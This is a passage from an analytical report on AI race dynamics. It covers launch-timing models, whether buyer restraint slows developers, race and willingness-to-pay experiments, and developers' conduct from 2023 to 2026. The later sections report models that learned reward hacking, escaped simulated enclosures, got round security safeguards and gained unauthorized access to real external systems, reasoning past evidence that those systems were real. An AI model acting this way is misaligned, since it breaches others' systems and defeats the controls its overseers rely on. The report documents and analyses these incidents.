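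With weaker tests and more similar products, developers can also wait too long. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, tests catch three quarters of flaws, the chance of a flaw is 15 per cent, and the first mover keeps only 60 per cent of the market. A developer that launches alone has an expected payoff of just 0.01, while its rival, which learns from the outcome, expects 0.34. If neither launches, each expects 0.13, so both wait. Their combined expected payoff is then 0.26, when it would be 0.35 if at least one of them launched.

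This is less launching than would be best for the developers, but it may be better for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe product would do great harm to society, it is generally best if neither developer launches in the first period. Their results also depend on a developer being able to withdraw a bad product before it does more damage. A developer may be able to do this with a model it runs on its own machines, but not with an open-weight model.

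Customers influence one number in this model, the share of the market that the first mover keeps. Choi and colleagues attribute that advantage partly to the data that users provide and partly to the difficulty of switching once an agent has learned a company's habits. In the 12 per cent example, both developers would wait if the first mover kept 62 per cent of the market instead of 80. Buyers who make sure they can change suppliers easily might therefore reduce the pressure on developers to race, without delaying their own purchases.

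### Whether buyers' delay reaches developers

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at the same rate however few people use it, and Gans's model has no developers at all. To see whether cautious buyers slow AI development, one has to trace the effect of their missing money:

slowdown = share of demand withheld × (1 − leakage) × response of pace to revenue.

Suppose buyers who account for 5 per cent of demand hold back. Other buyers or rival developers offset 60 per cent of this reduction, and each 1 per cent of lost revenue slows development by 0.3 per cent. Development then slows by 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent, about two days a year. Without the offset, it would slow by 1.5 per cent. Under the original assumptions, buyers would have to withhold 83 per cent of demand to slow development by 10 per cent. The 60 per cent and 0.3 per cent figures are illustrative,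 and the real ones could be much higher or lower.

Leakage is probably high when a developer is short of capacity. In April 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic had too few servers to meet demand, and its paying customers hit usage limits and outages. If one company had cancelled its subscription then, another would probably have used the capacity and paid the same price. A developer with spare capacity may have to cut its prices to find new customers. It can then replace all the lost use but not all the lost income, so leakage in the formula has to be measured in money. Economists' short-run estimates put the price elasticity of demand for language models just above one, meaning that a 1 per cent price cut raises use by slightly more than 1 per cent. If demand fell by 5 per cent at every price, a developer could fill its machines again by cutting prices by almost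 5 per cent, but it would still lose almost 5 per cent of its revenue.

A fall in revenue would probably slow an AI developer only slightly at first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-offering documents, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It could pay its researchers through a long slump in sales. It has also committed to buying much of its future computing power. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put its commitments to cloud companies at $475 billion or more, much of which it owes regardless of how much its customers use.

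Rapid growth in computing power also makes a small loss of it hard to notice. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another of Li Gan's models, computing power doubles every six months. A research path that would use half of a developer's computing power if started now would therefore use only an eighth if started a year later. At that rate of growth, a developer with 2 per cent less computing power than planned would be only about five days behind.

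Over several years, revenue matters more. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that pay according to use, and many customers can cut back with little or no notice. Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Expected revenue also affects borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which a separate company borrows money to buy chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays its lenders from the lease payments. Lenders who expected customers to stay away might charge more for the next deal or refuse it. Fewer data centres would then be built, which would slow development, but only if enough buyers held back for long enough to change forecasts. A developer with large bills could also respond to weak sales by rushing out a new product,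 which would have the opposite effect.

### Unsold computing capacity

Buyers who hold back might also speed up research for a while, because the computing power they leave unused can go to research instead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to the race model, Gan (2026) asks whether the computing power for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. The paper therefore does not cover customers who leave by choice, but its equations can still show how much difference they might make.

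At the start, customers use 45 per cent of computing power, capability research 50 per cent and safety research 5 per cent. If buyers withhold 5 per cent of demand and leakage is 60 per cent, the developer loses 2 per cent of its customer use, which frees 0.9 percentage points of its computing power. If capability research gets all of it, its share rises from 50 to 50.9 per cent, an increase of 1.8 per cent. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research becomes about 0.9 per cent faster, which is more than the 0.6 per cent slowdown from lost revenue.

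The balance changes if customers start out using a smaller share of the computing power. According to Herrera and Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Gan, using the same filing, puts the share for paying customers at no more than 27 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for each split.

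| Customers' computing compared with research | Slowdown from lost revenue | Speed-up if research gets all the freed capacity | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 50 (Gan's model) | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% faster |
| 27 to 73 (Gan's upper limit for Anthropic) | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% slower |
| 2.4 to 9.7 (Anthropic's reported spending) | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% slower |

If customers boycott a developer, it can move the chips that served them to research within days or weeks, while the lost revenue may take years to reduce what the developer builds. A boycott could therefore speed up research at first and slow it down later.

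It is uncertain how much of the freed capacity would go to research. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests that moving it is easy. But Anthropic also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. A developer could instead rent out its spare chips. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, agreed in May 2026 to supply computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Through such deals, capacity that customers leave unused at one developer could end up training a competitor's model.

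For this reason, some people who want slower development would like customers to have more computing power. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplies many of Gan's numbers, proposes reserving a minimum share of computing power for customers and another for safety research, which would limit how much remains for building stronger models.

How the developer uses the freed capacity could matter more than how much is freed. In Gan's main scenario, moving about ten percentage points of computing power from customers to safety research, with capability research unchanged, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Doing most of the extra safety work early lowers it to about 51 per cent. These figures depend on the same assumed dangers as the race model, and on optimistic assumptions about how much safety research achieves. If those ten points went to capability research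 instead, Gan's equations imply that the most advanced stage would arrive about a month sooner. A buyer cannot control how the capacity is used just by staying away. In Gan's model, a regulator decides, and can monitor and enforce the developer's use of computing power. A real regulator would struggle to do this, because safety research can be hard to distinguish from capability research, and some work advances both.

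## Experiments on racing and on buyers' choices

Economists' formal models assume that people have certain motives, but can't show whether real people act on them. Experimenters can test this by paying people to play out a race or by having them choose between AI products, but few have done so. The closest test of a race between developers is a small online game, and the experiments on buyers mostly concern privacy, which is only one part of safety.

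### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each play a company racing to develop a technology. They published their main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported none of them. Players did not act more safely when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they raced. Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern described in the paper's title later, when they explored the data.

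In each round of the game, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, and after that each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. In each round, players earn 1 unit each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who gets furthest wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

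The winner, but not the loser, can lose all earnings from the race by choosing Unsafe. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk, which is 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60 per cent version would have a 30 per cent chance of losing those earnings.

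The table shows one player's expected earnings in units, calculated with Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 60 and 90 per cent, two players who both choose Safe earn far more than two who both choose Unsafe. But a player who expects the rival to choose Unsafe does better by choosing it too, because falling behind means losing the prize. Firms in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model are in much the same position.

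The main analysis covers 338 players from the second round on. They chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and the 90 per cent versions, and 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent version, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in regressions that adjust for players' age, sex and nationality. It is also harder to tell what effect the level of risk had because the three versions ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent version, 23 per cent in the 60 and 43 per cent in the 90.

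### Copying a rival and falling behind

Players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had, which is the clearest pattern in the results. In the main regressions, the coefficient on a rival's last Unsafe choice is about 0.6 in log-odds, so the odds of choosing Unsafe rise by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of regression they had originally planned, which allows each pair its own underlying tendency to choose Unsafe. In that regression, the factor falls to about 1.3 and is just short of significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, such as a bad start that neither player forgave.

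The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant if the regression includes the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). The effect also depends on what the players had just done. Adding up the coefficients shows almost no effect of position when only the rival had chosen Unsafe. When the player had chosen Unsafe, a player in the lead was slightly more likely to choose it again. One likely reason is that choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

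Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model, in which a simulated population gradually adopts whichever strategies earn the most. A player can always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy the rival's last choice. If successful strategies spread quickly, always choosing Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, copying after an Unsafe start dominates at 60 per cent, and copying after a Safe start dominates at 90 per cent. Always choosing Safe never lasts, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, keep a half-step lead and win with almost no risk.

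That version of the model predicts almost no Unsafe choices at 90 per cent, but real players chose Unsafe more than half the time there. The model fits the players best when successful strategies spread very slowly and random changes of strategy are common, so it is only weak evidence about why they chose as they did.

### From players to companies

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increases risk-taking. That would require a comparison group of people who developed the technology alone. Players could also see each other's choices and accumulated risk after every round, while real developers seldom know how carefully a rival tests. A developer may become careless because it suspects a rival is, or may not notice that a rival is careless.

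In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had caused it. In Gan's race model, a developer counts only its own share of a danger that falls on everyone, so it has less reason to be careful than these players had. In other ways, the players had less reason to be careful than real developers do. They were individuals playing for £2, with no board, lawyers or reputation to consider, and no regulator could punish an Unsafe choice.

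The game also had no customers, but its payoffs allow a rough estimate of how much they would have had to pay to change a player's choice. Suppose customers paid a bonus for each Safe choice, and the rival always chose Unsafe. In the 60 per cent version, a player who always chose Safe would need about 2.4 extra units a round to earn as much as by always choosing Unsafe. In the 10 per cent version, the bonus would have to be 6.2 units, more than twice the most that a player can normally earn in a round. In this game, a smaller bonus is enough when carelessness is already dangerous for the developer, so customers have to pay much more if most of the danger falls on other people.

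### Buyers under pressure from other buyers

Buyers can also fear falling behind. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription for their child's schoolwork. The experiments gave parents a financial reason to answer honestly. According to *AI for homework*, a summary by ECONtribute, a research institute involved in the work, parents considered cases in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other young people used AI, and offered more as the share rose. Social forces increased their willingness to pay by more than 60 per cent.

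Bursztyn and colleagues also gave some parents information about possible harms from unrestricted use. This lowered parents' opinion of AI and increased support for banning it in schools, but did not change how much they would pay. Follow-up experiments suggested that parents were responding to social pressure, since learning how many others used AI barely changed their view of its quality.

These parents resemble the developers in the formal models, who race on their own but might prefer a rule that slows everyone. Leakage could also be negative if one family's restraint makes AI feel less necessary to others, so that they buy less too. This seems most likely where buyers compete and can see what others do. Companies in the same industry sometimes meet both conditions, but nobody has shown that they respond as parents do.

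### What people pay for privacy

The experiments that come closest to measuring demand for safer AI mostly concern personal data. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people choose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalized one worth 35 (50 coins were worth a dollar). To use the AI, people had to submit personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and cost them 30 coins. Some knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, and others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 per cent. A comparison group faced a lottery that could impose the same loss without any leak.

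When people knew the odds, about half used the AI, whether they faced a possible data leak or a lottery. When they didn't know the odds, 56 per cent used the AI if they faced the lottery, 42 per cent if the AI might leak their preferences, and 34 per cent if it might leak their age, gender and income. A developer that published a credible estimate of the risk might therefore sell more than one that issued a vague warning.

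Erlei and colleagues then offered a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. Each person named the most they would pay, and a computer drew a price at random. Anyone who bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price, so nobody could gain by bidding too low. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. The label could save each person at most 15 coins, the difference in value between the two baskets.

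Erlei and colleagues interpret these bids as strong demand for transparency, but there are other possible explanations. The computer accepted bids from 0 to 30, so someone who didn't know what to bid might have settled near the middle. People in the lottery group, who faced no risk of a leak, bid about as much as the rest, so they may have been paying to remove uncertainty of any kind.

The sums are larger in an experiment with hypothetical subscriptions. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at the firm Profound, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants six times to choose one of two plans or neither. The plans differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. Zou used the choices to estimate how much users valued each protection.

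| Protection | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

Users valued keeping reviewers out at $15.24 a month for highly sensitive tasks, but they didn't have to pay it, and only 18 per cent said they had ever bought a plan for better privacy. Price was the main reason for 38 per cent of choices, a larger share than for any protection.

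Privacy is also an imperfect stand-in for safety. These users most wanted to avoid having staff read their conversations, but this protects other people when a developer has staff read suspicious conversations to catch misuse.

### Safety against price and capability

Some choice experiments include qualities closer to safety. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, asked 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China, to choose one of two hypothetical health chatbots or neither. The women preferred complete accuracy, free access and privacy protection.

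Results on transparency differ. Japanese consumers valued it above performance, according to Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024). In another choice experiment, *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, people preferred assistants that could explain themselves, but small extra costs were enough to offset that preference, according to a summary by the Technical University of Munich. Accuracy and explanations both benefit the user directly, so these results don't show what people would pay to protect someone else.

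Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a plan for a larger experiment, in which about 5,000 Americans would each make ten choices between assistants that vary in provider, performance, access and price. The plan lists no safety feature, so the experiment won't measure how much buyers value safety.

Professional buyers may choose differently from consumers, because they spend an organization's money and may have to answer for failures. No published experiment appears to have asked procurement staff to trade an AI system's safety against its price and capability. Interviews with American city employees in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) suggest that price would matter a lot. Cost was central to their decisions, and one city had paid only $5 for a trial of generative AI. Buyers of traditional software also seldom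 ask basic questions about whether a system works, because they tend to assume that its programmers got it right.

### What a better experiment would measure

An experimenter who wanted to learn what buyers would pay for safety would have to vary safety separately from price and capability, and state who bears the harm. Suppose an insurer's agent settles 100,000 claims a year and makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000, while a safer agent makes one in every 2,000. If each mistake costs the insurer 200 and the policyholder 800, the safer agent saves the insurer 10,000 a year and its policyholders 40,000. An insurer that pays up to 10,000 a year more for the safer agent may only be protecting itself. Paying more than that would suggest that it also cares about policyholders, or about its reputation with them.

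Buyers would also need the option to refuse both products, wait, or buy one with limits on its use. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something for an AI agent, but trust did not reliably predict how much they would pay. Safety could likewise be a condition for buying at all, which an experiment would not detect if it forced people to pick a product.

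Waiting would be much harder on some people than on others. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, researchers asked American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The mean in March 2026 was $124.50 but the median was only $11.40, because most people would accept a small payment and a minority would need a very large one.

In *PRISM-X* (2026), people tried four AI models and bid real money for a weekly subscription to each, knowing they might have to buy one. The same method would work for testing how buyers choose between models with different safety records.

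The experiment would need sellers as well. Players in a race like Fernández Domingos and Han's could sell to real buyers after each round and decide how much to spend on safety. Some groups would have one seller and others two, and in half the groups of each kind, buyers would see an accurate safety rating. The experimenter could then measure how much a rival reduces a seller's safety spending, and how much of that lost spending returns when buyers see the rating.

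## What developers did under competition, 2023 to 2026

Most of the evidence about how developers have behaved comes from the developers themselves. A few outsiders have documented how models behaved in tests, but they have mostly had to rely on a company's own statement that it stopped training. This limited evidence from 2023 to 2026 includes signs of haste, but also several pauses by leading developers while close rivals kept working.

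### Fast launches and short tests

After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Google and Microsoft hurried to present their own chatbots. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine a day later. An advertisement for Bard showed it getting a fact about a space telescope wrong. Microsoft capped the length of Bing conversations within two weeks because long ones had turned hostile or bizarre. OpenAI, by contrast, spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Microsoft then confirmed that Bing had been using a version of GPT-4 before that release.

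In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had shortened the safety tests for its GPT-4o model to one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to assess OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. It linked the shorter testing time to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

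METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, confirmed part of this when it wrote that it had relatively little time to assess OpenAI's o3 model. The rest depends on accounts from anonymous staff and testers. A shorter test can be as good as a longer one if more of it is automated, and the reports do not include the test results needed to tell whether these were.

### Promises that depend on rivals

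Developers have also written into their policies how a rival's conduct could change their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists two promises that recur in these policies: to stop releasing models and to stop developing them if a dangerous ability appears before the protections against it are ready. The three leading developers each allow themselves exceptions to these promises.

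OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 policy that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic similarly wrote in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protections".

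Anthropic loosened its promise further in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. The new one commits it to delay development if its leaders think both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic has therefore promised much less for times when it is level with its rivals, as it often is. One of its executives said that promises by a single company made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Another defender of the change at Anthropic said it was mainly meant to correct design flaws in the old policy.

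These clauses are better evidence of competitive pressure than launch dates, because in them the companies themselves name their rivals' conduct as a reason to lower their safeguards. The clauses don't show that any company has done so, and no developer appears to have announced lowering a safeguard under one of them.

A conditional promise can also support restraint, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a real developer has to guess how well its rivals protect an unreleased model, and will be tempted to guess that they protect it badly.

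### Anthropic's spring of 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the clearest account of a developer moving faster than its safety work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and an automatic score rewards its successes. Developers call each task, together with its scoring system, an environment. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments "faster than our systems could vet them". In February it had discarded three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of cheating.

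In April Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used for its production models. The freeze lasted about a month, and the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments as faulty and repaired them before using them again. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most of the reassigned teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

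To test what such faults can do, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then put it into simulated security tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Poor quality control can therefore make a model more dangerous as well as less thoroughly tested. The tests don't show how much the faults Anthropic missed affected its real models, though the company suspects that they contributed to the incidents of that summer.

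Anthropic doesn't blame rivals for its backlog, and a company with no competitors might also let its training outgrow its checks. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, the episode does show that a leading developer was willing to hold up part of its work for a month without any law requiring it. The company disclosed the freeze only on 31 August, so someone looking for signs of restraint in May would have missed it.

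In an unusual release in April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and partners could use it to strengthen their defences. Anthropic also released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to partners without the usual cyber safeguards, while ordinary customers could buy Claude Fable 5, which has them. OpenAI adopted the practice too. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that by September both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first.

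The danger of misuse is reason enough for the limited release, but Anthropic's shortage of servers that month may have been another. The restriction slowed public access but not development. Anthropic kept using its models internally, including to search for weaknesses in its own testing sandboxes.

### Models that acted outside their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A supplier had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet after the models had been told they had no access to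 it.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that its models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and staff.

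Outsiders have confirmed more about these incidents than about anything else the developers did that year. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its own tests. Most involved Mythos 5 and two involved an OpenAI model. Meta reported similar behaviour in internal testing. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined OpenAI's incident.

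One developer's disclosure led a direct competitor to look for problems it had missed and then publish them, which is a small example of a race to the top. None of this establishes that competition caused the incidents.

### The training pauses

OpenAI first stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much other work that did not yet meet its new security rules. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI moved safety research to the new secure systems first.

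OpenAI held back Astra because the model might have reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the safety framework that defines this level. A developer may have good reason to update a document written mostly in 2023. But if it does so just as a model approaches the limit, outsiders can no longer judge its next decision against a fixed standard.

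According to Axios, Anthropic argued on 19 August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But on 31 August it disclosed that it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by then.

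In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) correctly presents Anthropic as the second company to reveal a pause. But Anthropic's pause probably began before OpenAI's announcement on 18 August, because it lasted several weeks and had mostly ended by 31 August. The order of the announcements therefore doesn't show that Anthropic copied OpenAI.

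Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI paused again in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge, says the halt began on 20 September and covered all training, evaluation and tool use of those models. If that is right, it was broader than the August pause, even though OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening its safeguards.

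The table lists the main holds in 2026 on training or on training tasks. The descriptions and durations come from the developers or from reports of what they said.

| Began | Developer | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
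| Summer | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | At least a week |
| November | Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

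OpenAI reported that the pauses brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. That expense continues after a pause ends, and spending of this kind is better evidence of restraint than signing a letter.

### Why timing doesn't settle the cause

Any of several earlier events might explain OpenAI's pause in August. Its models had broken into outside systems in July. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the pauses to the letter. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares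 to the public, which gave them a reason to look responsible.

OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models may also have had a financial motive. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) notes that OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was above $11.5 billion. Some online commentators suspected that the pause was marketing, or wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

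The mid-August pause came after all these events, so its timing doesn't show which of them mattered. OpenAI first restricted work in which models could run code or reach the internet, the conditions that had made the July incident possible. A company that only wanted to save money would have had no particular reason to start there, so the incident is a likely cause of the first restrictions. That choice is weaker evidence about why the largest planned run stayed on hold, since a shortage of money or chips could also have kept it there.

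Developers also delay models for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model because engineers struggled to improve it enough. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek's next model was late after trouble training on Huawei chips. If either company had called its delay a safety measure, outsiders would have found the claim hard to contradict.

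Meta reported similar behaviour by its models and announced no training pause, which weakly suggests that an incident alone doesn't force a developer to pause. But Meta's incidents may have been less serious, or it may have paused without telling anyone, as Anthropic did in April.

A decision can also have more than one cause. An incident might explain why a developer stopped, and fear of rivals might explain why it stopped for two weeks instead of two months. To find out, an investigator would need to know how long the company's safety staff had asked for and who overruled them, which none of the companies has published. Liu reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and said that the pause would affect later ones. The immediate competitive disadvantage to OpenAI was therefore smaller than the word "pause" suggests.

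Customers are the least likely cause of a slowdown. Nolan mentions them mainly as a reason not to slow down too much, since they might leave for a more capable model.

### The White House Accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, quickly endorsed the idea. A TechRadar opinion piece of 16 September, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, pointed out that none of the three had named a model he would delay.

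The government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The executives who met Trump that day included OpenAI's president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

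The Accord did not call for anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Because the signatures are public, outsiders can confirm that the companies agreed to the text, but they can't yet tell whether the audits will find anything or what would happen to a company that ignored the result.

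The Accord can't have caused the pauses of August and September, which came before it, but it may have helped to spread the use of embedded evaluators. In the September essay, Amodei had committed Anthropic to evaluators of the kind that Fudenberg and Koh suggest. Anthropic has since begun working with some, and by Amodei's account the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". That sequence fits a race to the top, but the evidence would be stronger if a rival that had resisted evaluators then let them in and recorded why.

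### Anthropic's measures in November

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November until at least January. This was the longest hold on training for which either company had given a length. Amodei (2026) described the decision and proposed new laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

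That headline is slightly misleading. Anthropic postponed the start of training and gave no release date for the model, so nobody can check later whether the release was six weeks late.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also nearly half of the gap that Raschka measured between the best Chinese open-weight model and the leading closed ones. But a delay can erase much of a developer's lead and still do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that slowdown with a model built by the AI Futures Project. The median estimate was two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The slowdown is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

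Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. During the wait, capabilities researchers must use an older model. The policy is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
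|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and they are very uncertain. They assume that the wait applies to every new model, so its effects add up, whereas pretraining is postponed only once. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Lifland's group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has reason to find company measures too weak, but it judged the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

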